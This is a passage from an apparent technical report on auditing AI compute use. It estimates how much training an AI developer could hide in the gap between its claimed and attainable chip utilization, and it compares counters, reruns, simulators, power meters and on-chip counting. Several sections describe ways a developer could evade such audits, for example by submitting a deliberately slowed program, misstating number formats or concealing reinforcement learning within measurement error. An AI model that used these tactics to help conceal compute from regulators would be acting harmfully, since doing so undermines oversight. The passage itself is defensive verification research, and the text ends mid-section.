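If a better-tuned version of the run could have reached a higher utilization, the declared work would have needed only C ÷ (P × attainable) hours. Dividing this by H gives the share of the hours that the declared work really required, and the rest is the unaccounted share:

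unaccounted share = 1 − (claimed ÷ attainable)

A developer who uses the free hours for other work, also at the attainable utilization, can perform extra FLOP equal to the declared FLOP × (attainable utilization ÷ claimed utilization − 1).

| Claimed utilization | Attainable utilization | Unaccounted share of hours | Possible undeclared work, relative to declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% | 200% |
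| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 35% | 45% | 22% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% | 20% |

The last three rows all have a gap of 10 percentage points, but the developer claiming 10 percent utilization could free three times as large a share of its hardware time as the one claiming 50 percent. An uncertainty in percentage points therefore means little without the utilization level.

The formula doesn't use the lower end of the plausible range. An auditor needs it only to decide whether an inefficient developer might be honest.

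### The range for one run

The range of 20 to 60 percent covers many developers, models and chips, but it is narrow compared with what is possible across all AI work. Baker and colleagues put chip utilization between below 1 percent and around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation. If an auditor accepted any figure within those limits, a developer could claim that about four days of real work had occupied a cluster for a whole year.

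An auditor, however, assesses one developer at a time. The developer declares a model and a number of tokens, and inspectors can find out which chips the cluster contains. Given these facts, the relevant range extends up to the utilization that a skilled team could have reached with this model on this cluster, using the software that existed at the time.

Two research projects that trained models on H100s in BF16 had utilization near opposite ends of the general range, but it varied little within each project. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip across its runs, or 56 percent of peak, with a standard deviation of 1.9 trillion. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish models for legal text, reports a median MFU of 20.3 to 20.7 percent across the training phases of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18.7 percent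 for a larger one.

The conditional range should be wider than that small variation. A team that runs at 20 percent month after month may just have untuned software, and a developer planning to hide something could keep its utilization at 20 percent on purpose. The auditor needs to know what the team could have reached, and other people's results on similar models are better evidence of that than the team's own record. The models must be similar because a model with 1.7 billion parameters gives each chip less work between exchanges of data than a large one does, so the Turkish project may have been unable to reach 56 percent whatever its engineers did.

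The date of the software also matters. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports NVIDIA's own figures for the speed of its training software on the GB300, which rose from 1,088 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in November 2025 to 1,648 trillion in June 2026. If both tests used the same model and number format, an auditor still using the November figure in June would have missed 34 percent of the accelerator-hours.

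Something similar happened on older chips. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes tests on more than 2,000 H100s. According to an automated summary of the report, MFU for a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent in December on the same hardware. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but if they are right, software improvements moved MFU across half of the general range in a single year.

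Misidentifying the chip would cause a larger error. NVIDIA reports that 512 of its GB300s complete a benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B up to 4.2 times as fast as 512 chips from the H100's generation, so an auditor who mistook one for the other could misjudge the hours a run takes by the same factor.

Detailed inputs can make predictions quite accurate. *MoFa* (2025) describes a performance model whose inputs are the cluster's hardware, how the developer divides the work among chips, the software optimizations, and arrangements for handling failures. For a 70-billion-parameter model, its predictions were 99.6 percent accurate on 128 GPUs and 97.65 percent accurate on 1,024. The error grew about sixfold as the cluster grew eightfold, so it could well be larger on the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier run.

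*MLSYSIM* (2026) applies another such model to Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and predicts an MFU of 39.1 percent, within Meta's reported range of 38 to 43 percent. The calculation starts from an assumed utilization of 42 percent and reduces it by 7 percent for losses at scale. Because the prediction depends mostly on that assumption, its agreement with Meta's range is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

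Even a perfect performance model predicts only how fast the *declared* configuration runs. If the developer secretly divided the work among its chips more efficiently, the prediction would still match the declaration, and the auditor would not detect the chip time left over. The auditor must either verify the configuration or search for the fastest one the developer could have used.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice of utilization range greatly changes how much other work the cluster could have done. Under the detailed count, Meta's 30.84 million hours correspond to an end-to-end utilization of 37 percent. If an auditor instead uses the general limit of 60 percent, the declared work would have needed only 19 million hours, leaving 11.8 million in which the cluster could have done 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of other work.

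Suppose the auditor instead assumes an MFU of 43 percent, the best of any stage of this run, and an effective training time of 95 percent, which Meta later reached on a larger cluster. Attainable utilization is then 41 percent, and only 2.9 million hours remain unaccounted for. That is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the earlier amount. The auditor would still have to justify the 43 percent. If such a model could reach an MFU of 54 percent with the software of late 2024, the same declaration for a run a year later would leave 28 percent of the hours unaccounted for, instead of 10 percent.

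### How errors combine

The auditor's estimate of attainable utilization has several inputs, and each can be wrong. As an illustration, take these errors:

- 12 percent for the MFU that a skilled team could reach
- 5 percent for the number of operations in the declared run
- 5 percent for effective training time
- 6 percent for how the clock speeds on this cluster differ from those on the clusters used for comparison

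The 5 percent for operations is a mid-range value. Reflection AI estimates that attention made up about 2 percent of model FLOP in Beam's pretraining, where each token attended only to its own document. In contrast, a full count of attention for DeepSeek-V3 added 27 percent to 6N.

Treat each number as a standard deviation, so that the true value is within that distance of the estimate about two thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, some will probably be too high while others are too low, and they partly cancel. Statisticians combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root:

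√(12² + 5² + 5² + 6²) = √230 ≈ 15 percent

If all four errors point in the same direction, nothing cancels:

12 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 28 percent

(The inputs multiply, so the exact result is 1.12 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.06 = 1.31, or 31 percent. The simple sum is a good approximation for small errors.)

Suppose the auditor's best estimate of attainable utilization equals the developer's claim, so there seems to be no slack. If the true value is 15 percent higher than the estimate, 13 percent of the hours (1 − 1/1.15) could be free. If it is 28 percent higher, 22 percent could be. The 15 percent margin is only one standard deviation, and the true value exceeds the estimate by more than that about one time in six. Allowing two standard deviations would raise the margin to 30 percent, even if the errors are independent.

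Unintentional errors can reasonably be assumed independent, but a developer with something to hide would bias its figures so that the errors all go in the same direction. It could report slightly too many operations and slightly too many failures, both of which would make the run look more demanding than it was. An auditor might therefore combine its own measurement errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, then add the full uncertainty of each figure it takes from the developer. If the developer supplies the operation count and the effective training time, the total is √(12² + 6²) + 5 + 5, or about 23 percent.

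Squaring the errors also gives the largest one disproportionate weight. If the errors are independent, removing one of the 5 percent errors would reduce the total from 15.2 to 14.3 percent, while halving the 12 percent error would reduce it to 11 percent. An auditor with limited resources would therefore gain most from better evidence on attainable MFU.

### Averaging over many jobs

A cluster may run hundreds of jobs in a year, and it is tempting to think that the errors will average out. For random errors, they do. If the auditor's estimate for each job has an independent error of 12 percent, the error of the total over n jobs of equal size is

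12% ÷ √n

which is 1.2 percent for 100 jobs.

An error that every job shares does not average out. If the auditor's estimate is 6 percent too low for all 100 jobs, the total is also 6 percent too low, and adding a thousand more jobs wouldn't reduce that error. The combined random and shared error would fall from about 13 percent for a single job to 6.1 percent for 100, then hardly change as more jobs were added.

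Shared errors are common because the jobs use the same chips and the same software. In the tests in *LLMQ*, the L40S fell a quarter short of its advertised peak, NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer reached about 70 percent of its peak, and an RTX 5060 Ti reached up to 108 percent. An auditor who assumed that multiplications on all three could reach their official peaks would overestimate the capacity of every L40S job by a third and make honest developers look suspicious. The same auditor would underestimate the capacity of every 5060 Ti job and miss some real slack. Frontier clusters don't use these chips, but H100s also fall short of their data sheet. *Deep Ignorance* cites an engineering guide that puts their achievable speed for matrix multiplication at 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80 percent of the official peak.

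The runs in *Deep Ignorance* could share an error much larger than their standard deviation of a third of a percent. If the software that logged their speed included full recomputation, every run's reported MFU would be too high by the same factor, and the true MFU would be 42 percent instead of 56. Comparing the runs with each other would not reveal this error.

Heat slows all 16,384 of Meta's GPUs together at midday, so the resulting daily variation of 1 to 2 percent in throughput averages out over several days but not across GPUs. If the whole site is hotter than the clusters used for comparison, neither kind of averaging removes that difference.

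Random errors may also average out less than expected from the number of jobs, because one large run often dominates a frontier cluster. If one job takes half the hours and 50 small ones take 1 percent each, a random error of 12 percent per job produces an error of about 6 percent in the total. If all 51 jobs were the same size, the error in the total would be 1.7 percent.

### Small percentages of large clusters

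The slack in FLOP determines whether a cluster has enough compute left over for a violation, so the same percentage of slack can be harmless on a small cluster and serious on a large one.

Erben and colleagues identify xAI's cluster in Memphis as the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. The peak capacity of such a cluster over a year is

100,000 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

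One percentage point of utilization is then about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would have used only 1.2 percentage points of utilization.

| H100s running for a year | Peak capacity (FLOP) | One point of utilization (FLOP) | Points equal to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 32 |
| 16,384 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
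| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |

An auditor could be wrong about attainable utilization by 30 percentage points on the smallest of these clusters and still rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but on the largest it would have to be right to within a third of a point. Even the *MoFa* model isn't that accurate. Its error on 1,024 GPUs was 2.35 percent, which is 0.9 points at 40 percent utilization, or nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 H100s over a year.

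A shorter accounting period reduces the amount of compute that could be hidden within it. Over one month, one percentage point of utilization on the largest cluster is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a developer could hide a little compute every month and use it to continue the same training run, so the auditor also has to add up the amounts that could be hidden in each period.

Measuring compute in FLOP can understate the problem when the hidden work is reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts takes many accelerator-hours but little arithmetic. Beam's reinforcement learning took up to 7 million GB300-hours, or about 16 million H100-hours if each GB300 counts as 2.3 H100s, the ratio of their BF16 peaks. A cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million hours a year. If its developer claims 40 percent utilization but could have reached 41, the same work would have left 21 million hours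 free, roughly enough for a reinforcement-learning run the size of Beam's.

### A cluster with both kinds of training

When a cluster divides its time between pretraining and reinforcement learning, each phase has its own gap between claimed and attainable utilization. The following calculation assumes that:

- 100,000 H100s run for a year and spend half their hours on each phase, with nothing else on the cluster
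- pretraining has a claimed end-to-end utilization of 35 percent, and 45 percent is attainable
- reinforcement learning has a claimed utilization of 10 percent, and 20 percent is attainable

The figures for reinforcement learning are close to those for the fixed set of long rollouts in the previous section. Those rollouts would have taken 72 hours at peak, but 350 or 730 hours in practice, depending on idle time and speculative decoding. The auditor in this example already knows the model, the number of tokens, the rollout lengths and the average batch size.

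| Phase | Accelerator-hours | Unaccounted share | Free hours | FLOP if the hidden job is pretraining at 45% | FLOP if the hidden job is reinforcement learning at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 438 million | 22% | 97 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 438 million | 50% | 219 million | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| **Total** | **876 million** | **36%** | **316 million** | **5.1 × 10²⁶** | **2.3 × 10²⁶** |

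Both phases have a utilization gap of 10 points, but reinforcement learning frees more than twice as many hours as pretraining. Hours are the better comparison because a developer can use the time freed in one phase for the other kind of work. If it finishes the declared reinforcement learning in half the time, chips become available for months and can do pretraining at 45 percent utilization. The total compute in that case is about 13 times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

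The result depends on how the cluster divides its time. Let s be the share of hours that goes to reinforcement learning. It contributes more slack than pretraining when

0.50 × s > 0.22 × (1 − s)

which is true once s exceeds about 31 percent. Beam's developers spent up to 69 percent of their training hours on reinforcement learning. With that mix, the phase would account for 83 percent of the free hours.

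If the auditor knew only the model and the number of rollout tokens, the same work might have taken anywhere from 380 to 1,400 hours. The unaccounted share of the reinforcement-learning phase would rise from 50 to 73 percent, and nearly half of the cluster's time could be free. Better information about pretraining would do little to offset this. Showing that pretraining utilization could not have exceeded 38 percent would reduce the free hours in the original example only from 316 million to 254 million, of which 219 million would come from reinforcement learning.

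## Measurements that narrow the range

Chip readings, power meters, and timed repeats of the training program can replace much of an auditor's guesswork about attainable utilization. They work well against a hidden pretraining run, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but less well against hidden reinforcement learning, which can occupy chips for months while doing very little arithmetic.

### Counting active cycles

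On NVIDIA's chips, circuits called tensor cores do nearly all the matrix multiplication, and a built-in counter records the share of clock cycles in which they are executing instructions. Pedersen and colleagues combine this reading with the clock speed in a measure they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

OFU = share of active cycles × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

If an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and its clock averages 1,464 megahertz, 80 percent of its 1,830 megahertz maximum, its OFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. The calculation requires no information about the model, so it works for any job on the chip. OFU estimates HFU, not MFU, because the tensor cores are just as active when they repeat an operation or multiply padding.

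The H100's other circuits can run at 1,980 megahertz, and an auditor who divided by that clock speed would get a reading 8 percent too low. Each clock sample also records only the speed at that moment, but the resulting noise averages out quickly. With one sample every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the 95 percent margin of error was at most 0.22 percentage points.

To test the measure, NVIDIA's researchers ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. They knew how much arithmetic each multiplication required, so they could compare OFU with the true utilization. The raw readings were usually 1 or 2 percentage points too high because of padding. After they corrected for this, at least 99 percent of the readings on the H100 and at least 95 percent on the GB200 were within 2 points of the true value. The correction requires a separate profiling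 run that counts the padded operations, so an auditor would need access to the program or at least the sizes of its matrices.

OFU doesn't account for the number format, which is convenient for engineers but a problem for auditors. A reading of 40 percent on an H100 means 396 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 792 trillion in FP8. NVIDIA saw this effect on a training run with 6,144 GB200s. Switching from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone left the run's speed about the same but raised its OFU, because BF16 has a lower peak. A developer that declared BF16 but used FP8 could free up to half of the active cycles for other work, and the OFU would still look right. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of the format, such as the program itself.

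The measure also ignores the chip's ordinary cores. On an H100 these can do at most about 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 7 percent of the tensor cores' BF16 peak, so they would be poorly suited to hiding a large training run.

### Counters and reported MFU in real jobs

NVIDIA developed OFU after a review of its internal clusters found that training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 percent the reviewers considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, so nobody knew how efficient the rest were. If NVIDIA's teams averaged 20 percent on the company's own chips, low utilization alone is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something.

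Pedersen and colleagues then compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs on H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0 and 25.1 percent, but for individual jobs the figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The correlation across all jobs was 0.53, rising to 0.78 when the researchers excluded 82 jobs whose software had calculated MFU incorrectly. Even then, the figures differed by more than 10 points for about one job in six, and the researchers don't explain why.

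The two figures agreed better for large jobs, which matter more for compute accounting. For every group of jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points. The 4.1-point difference is still about 12 percent of that group's average MFU of 35 percent, though some of it may come from recomputation rather than errors in the counters.

The counters can help an auditor catch a miscalculated MFU, as one of the 82 excluded jobs shows. The job used 288 GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Its reported MFU was 54.27 percent, which would have made it one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, but its OFU was 25.58 percent. The model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the experts' arithmetic as if they received all 2,048. This error roughly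 tripled the reported FLOP. With the correct formula, MFU was 18.45 percent.

An auditor who had only the reported 54 percent would have concluded that the job left almost no room for hidden work. The counters rule out that figure even if the auditor knows nothing about the model, because chips can't complete more model FLOP than the hardware FLOP they execute. A developer therefore can't hide spare capacity by claiming that its declared run used more FLOP than the counters recorded.

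The corrected MFU still leaves a gap, since the chips executed 1.39 times the model FLOP. Full recomputation and 4 percent padding would together produce almost exactly that ratio, but the paper doesn't say whether the job used recomputation. In another job, on 256 GB200s, the team did find the cause. The job reported an MFU of 26 percent and had an OFU of 34 percent, a ratio of 1.31. The software used full recomputation, and when the team added the repeated forward pass to its formula, the reported figure rose to 33 percent. (Strictly speaking, that made it an HFU.)

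### What remains after counting

Once the auditor knows the hardware FLOP, idle chips no longer create uncertainty about the total amount of arithmetic. What remains is the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP:

hardware FLOP ÷ model FLOP = recomputation × padding × repeated steps

Assume that the model FLOP include attention, and that the auditor has confirmed the number formats. A developer could claim full recomputation, 3 percent padding, and 1 percent of steps repeated after failures:

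4/3 × 1.03 × 1.01 = 1.39

If the run really used no recomputation, had 2 percent padding and repeated nothing, the ratio would be 1.02. The developer could use the difference for undeclared work equal to 37 percent of the declared run.

Counters alone would not lower the limit in the earlier example, where a claimed utilization of 35 percent and an attainable utilization of 45 percent gave a limit of 29 percent. They would help if the auditor had to allow for an attainable utilization of 60 percent, which would raise the limit to 71 percent.

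The auditor gains much more by also checking the recomputation. If the program and a calculation of its memory use confirm that the run repeated none of the forward pass, the honest ratio must be between 1.02 and 1.04. That range leaves 2 percent of the declared run uncertain, and a counter error of 1 percentage point on a reading of 35 percent adds about 3 percent, for a total of about 5 percent.

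In the earlier example, where 100,000 H100s spend half of a year's hours on pretraining, this would reduce the largest pretraining run that could be hidden in those hours from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

If the hidden job is reinforcement learning, the same 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could take many more accelerator-hours, 38 million at 20 percent utilization or 77 million at 10 percent. Without counters, the limit was 97 million hours. A job the size of Beam's reinforcement learning, about 16 million H100-hours, could still fit within the counters' error.

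Padding is a larger problem when the declared job is reinforcement learning. Suppose a model adds one token to each of 8 sequences and the software uses tiles with 64 rows. The tensor cores then do eight times the useful arithmetic. An H100's useful utilization can't exceed 3 percent with 8 sequences, but its OFU could be as high as 22 percent. Software can choose smaller tiles for small batches, so the real effect varies. An auditor who allowed only for the 2 to 3 percent padding found for large matrices would attribute most of that activity to undeclared work, and one who accepted any amount of padding could miss a hidden job. The auditor would need to get the batch sizes from the logs of the software that generated the rollouts.

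The counters don't show what the arithmetic was for either, so a multiplication in a declared run looks the same as one in a hidden run. NVIDIA collected its readings from cooperative users through ordinary monitoring software, but a dishonest developer could change such readings before sending them to an auditor.

### Timing the declared steps

An auditor can avoid much of the uncertainty about utilization by measuring how long a training step takes:

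accelerator-hours = steps × chips × average step time ÷ 3,600

Suppose a developer declares one million steps on 16,384 chips, and sampled steps take 6 seconds each on the same cluster. The run should then have taken 27.3 million accelerator-hours. If the developer had the chips for 30 million hours, the other 2.7 million must have gone to failures, saving checkpoints, idle periods or undeclared work. The auditor can calculate this without knowing the MFU or the correct way to count attention.

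Job logs contain a time for every step, but the developer could have altered them. Baker and colleagues propose that an auditor choose pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, rerun the training between them, and confirm that the first checkpoint leads to the second. Small random differences in how chips calculate can prevent an exact match, so the auditor would have to allow for some variation. Timing the reruns would also provide an independent check on whether the logged speeds were plausible.

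ByteDance's straggler study found that slowdowns are usually steady, so a sample can be small. If step times have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the average of 100 independent steps has a standard error of 0.5 percent. Rerunning 100 six-second steps would take 10 minutes, or one ten-thousandth of the declared run's chip time, plus the time to load the checkpoints. For reinforcement learning, the sample would have to include steps from throughout the run.

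The auditor should time the ordinary program without detailed profiling tools. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026) found that PyTorch's standard profiler increased step time by up to 20 percent in a 128-GPU job. An auditor who treated a step slowed by 20 percent as normal would leave about 17 percent of the run's time unexplained.

The most serious weakness of a timed rerun is that the developer chooses the program. One of NVIDIA's robotics teams accidentally left on a debugging option that made the software check every exchange between GPUs through a slow connection. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. Another developer could submit a program with such an option on and secretly run it with the option off. A rerun would confirm the slow speed, and up to 60 percent of the declared run's time would be free for other work.

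Baker and colleagues describe related tricks, such as declaring the same work twice or adding calculations to the submitted program that the developer never ran. They suggest checking for duplicates and using a compiler or an AI model to find unused calculations, though they consider the added calculations harder to deal with. They also note that developers may have to submit two versions of their program, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed, and the auditor would check that both give similar results.

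Reruns reveal a lot about the developer's work because they require the program, checkpoints and training data. One remedy is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have physically secured, where the auditor's software can run the checks without giving anyone the data. But a frontier run may need tens of thousands of chips, and timings from a few dozen may not apply to it.

### Predicting the speed of a large run from a small one

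To test a job on fewer chips, engineers have to reduce the model, the batch or the number of ways they divide the work, all of which affect speed. Xi and colleagues point out that this can change which part of the hardware limits the speed, so an improvement in the small test may not help the full run.

PrismLLM runs the original program on a few GPUs while imitating the rest of the cluster. It first runs a few workers at a time to record what each one calculates, what it sends and which results it has to wait for. It then combines these records into a timeline of the whole job. For the final test, selected workers run the real program on one group of GPUs, while a second group replays the messages they would have received from all the other workers. This can take as few as two machines.

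PrismLLM's average error in step time was 0.58 percent, and it can imitate clusters of up to 8,192 GPUs using fewer than 1 percent as many GPUs. A small trusted cluster could therefore provide useful timings for a much larger run. However, PrismLLM was designed for engineers who want the right answer, and an auditor would still have to confirm that the developer submitted the program it actually used.

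Simulators don't run the training program at all. They estimate the time for each calculation and each exchange of data, then work out which of them can overlap. The results depend heavily on how closely the simulator has been fitted to the system in question:

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| *MoFa*, 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs | 2.35% |
| vTrain, 1.8-billion-parameter model on Ascend chips | 1.86% |
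| A cluster simulator, 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 1.83% |
| Simulators that ignore or simplify competition for the network | up to 73.64% |

The vTrain result comes from *LM-SimBench*, in which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to compare simulators on the same measurements because most developers test theirs on different hardware and models. The researchers adjusted vTrain using ten ways of dividing up the training job and tested it on others. The error is an average over only six configurations, those for which both vTrain and a second simulator produced valid predictions.

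The test on two GPUs is weaker evidence. *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026) first measured 256 steps of the job, then used those measurements to predict the same job's time per step. The prediction was 1.945 seconds, and the actual time was 1.910. This shows that the simulator added the parts up correctly, but not that it could predict the time for a job that had not already been run.

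The 74 percent error comes from *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied clusters where several jobs share network connections and slow each other down. The error is for the average time that jobs took to finish, not for a single training step. A frontier run with its own network might avoid most of this problem, but an auditor of a shared cluster would need to know which jobs ran at the same time and where.

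Simulators also need new measurements when the hardware changes. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, tried to reproduce a formula that estimates running time from FLOP for layers of image-processing networks. On a newer GPU, layers with the same number of FLOP still took different times, as in the original study, but the formula generally underestimated those times. The experiment tested image-processing networks on one consumer GPU, so it provides little evidence about the size of the error for language models.

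A simulator's main advantage over a rerun is that it can test configurations the developer didn't declare. In the *LM-SimBench* test, vTrain ranked all six configurations correctly by speed. An auditor could use a simulator to search for a faster way of running the same model. The search covers only options the simulator can represent, so it would miss a new, faster multiplication method that the developer had kept secret.

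### Estimating arithmetic from power

Power meters have the advantage that they don't depend on software the developer controls. Baker and colleagues consider estimating the number of operations from the chips' power draw. In units of operations per joule, the calculation is

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P(t) is the power in watts at time t and e(t) is the number of operations the chip does with each joule of energy. The integral adds up the operations over the whole period. If a chip draws a steady 600 watts and does 667 billion FLOP per joule, it does 400 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

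Measuring P is easy, but e changes with the work and with the condition of the chip. Shorter number formats generally take less energy per operation. The values being processed also matter slightly, because circuits use energy when bits change, and bits change less often when many of the numbers are zero. Moving data to and from memory also takes energy, so a chip that is generating rollouts can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic. Some current leaks through the chip even when it is idle, and the amount depends on temperature.

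Clock speed has a large effect on FLOP per joule because power rises faster than speed. In a common simplified model, the power used for calculation grows with the cube of the clock speed. Suppose 150 of the chip's 600 watts are constant and the other 450 follow this rule. If the clock speed falls by 20 percent, the chip does 320 trillion FLOP/s and draws about 380 watts, which gives 842 billion FLOP per joule. An auditor who still assumed 667 billion would undercount the arithmetic by about a fifth.

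Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to model the relationship between power use and arithmetic with small errors when the kind of work is known, but they don't give a measured accuracy. If the kind of work is unknown, the same power reading could correspond to different amounts of arithmetic. In their example, with the same measured energy, one server could do 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, while a second could do 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could declare job A on the first server and job B on the second, for a total of 200 FLOP. If it swapped the jobs, it could do 400 FLOP, enough to complete both declared jobs with 200 FLOP left over. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the developer to assign jobs to the servers that do them most efficiently.

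A few standard meters can measure a whole data center's power use, but the auditor then has to subtract the power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each accelerator separately avoids this but could require thousands of meters between the chips and their power supplies. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

For now, power seems more useful as a check on other measurements than as a count of operations. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest this use in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* because power readings would be difficult for a developer to falsify without physical changes. If software reports that a chip was idle for a week but its meter shows high power use, the auditor has a good reason to investigate.

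### Secure counting on the chip

Petrie and Aarne also describe how accelerators could keep their own count of operations and attach it to the model they train. Each accelerator would have a small additional processor whose design outsiders can inspect, and a sealed enclosure that shows signs of tampering. The count would work as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on to clear its memory. The additional processor gives it a new identity and starts counting from zero.
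2. Whenever one accelerator sends data to another, its processor attaches a list of all the accelerators that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is already on the list, the processor keeps the higher count.

The list prevents double counting by keeping a separate count for each accelerator. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If they shared only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

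At the end of training, the model comes with a count of all the arithmetic that could have contributed to it. If the rest of the cluster did much more arithmetic beyond that count, the auditor knows those chips were working on something else. But each accelerator counts everything it has done since the operator last switched it on, so if a hidden job took turns with the declared one on the same chips, the declared model's count would include the hidden job's operations. The auditor would then have to compare that count with the recipe, and would again need to know how much of the excess was recomputation, padding or repeated steps.

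The additional processor could get its local count from performance counters, from the program the chip runs or from power use, so its count would be subject to the same errors. It would add protection against false reports, but this protection doesn't exist yet in the form Petrie and Aarne propose. They estimate that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on the system. Adding it to existing machines, perhaps by replacing their network cards, could be faster.

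Secure counting could also protect trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the devices could confirm that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number. For compute accounting, the devices might similarly confirm that unexplained operations stayed below an agreed share. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of confidential information and physical tampering among the unsolved problems.

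### Combining the measurements

The errors in the first two rows of this table are the possible undeclared work in the pretraining example above, while those for reruns, emulation and simulation are errors in the predicted time of the declared program.

| Method | Remaining error | Access required | Confidentiality cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters alone | 37% of the declared run | Readings from every chip, and the number formats | Low: shows when the chips were busy |
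| Counters with recomputation checked | 5% of the declared run | The same, plus the program and its memory use | Moderate: shows how the developer trains |
| Timed reruns | About 0.5% for 100 steps; no limit if the submitted program is slower than the real one | Program, data, checkpoints and the cluster for a few minutes | High, unless a trusted cluster does the check |
| Emulation on a few GPUs | 0.58% on average, with the same exception | Program and a few matching GPUs | High, unless a trusted cluster does the check |
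| Simulation | About 2% if well fitted; up to 74% if it neglects a shared network | Configuration and some timings | Moderate |
| Power | About 20% in the clock-speed example | Meters on servers or chips | Low |
| Secure counting on the chip | The same as for the counters it uses | New or modified hardware | Low, if the chips confirm only a limit |

Some of these methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. An auditor could record the OFU during a timed rerun and compare it with the average for the whole run. Suppose a developer's real program has an OFU of 40 percent, but the developer submits a version that is 2.5 times as slow. The OFU in the rerun would be 16 percent. If the developer used the time it saved for hidden pretraining, the average over the declared run's hours would be about 40 percent, and the auditor would immediately notice the difference.

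Hidden reinforcement learning could escape this check. The programming agents in *PEARL* generated text at about 0.25 percent of an H100's BF16 peak. If the weight updates ran at 40 percent, the whole job would average about 1 percent, because generation would take nearly all the time. The developer in the example could spend 60 percent of the declared run's hours on such a job and raise the average OFU only from 16 to 16.6 percent. Padding would make the job somewhat more visible, but the increase in OFU could easily be smaller than the counters' error.

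Memory traffic could reveal what the OFU misses. A chip generating text constantly reads the model's weights, while one waiting for a debugging check leaves its memory mostly idle. Petrie and Aarne note that hardware counters can also record memory access and communication between chips. If the auditor also measured these during the rerun, the developer would have to submit a program that matched the real cluster's arithmetic, memory traffic and communication.

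That would be hard if the declared job was pretraining, but much easier if it was reinforcement learning like the hidden job, because both sets of rollouts would put the same kinds of load on the chips. The auditor would then have to establish how many tokens per hour the declared software can generate. For the fixed set of long rollouts in the earlier example, a rerun could show whether the submitted program needs 350 hours or 730, but not whether a developer that submitted the 730-hour version had actually used the faster one.

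## How audit proposals treat unknown utilization

An auditor who can't measure the utilization a developer could have reached has to assume a value for it. The audit can miss hidden work if that value is too low, and honest developers will seem to have used their chips for undeclared work if it is too high. Proposals for verifying international agreements tend to assume high values. The European Union's reporting rules instead give developers a wide margin, but they were written for a different purpose.

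### Three ways to account for a cluster

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. In each, the auditor has already confirmed that the declared work took place, for example by rerunning parts of it, and now checks whether that work explains everything the cluster did.

A hypothetical developer runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million accelerator-hours, and honestly declares a training run of 3.0 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. The chips execute 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the software repeats every forward pass to save memory, so MFU is 35 percent and HFU is 47 percent.

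Option A counts hours and assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU)

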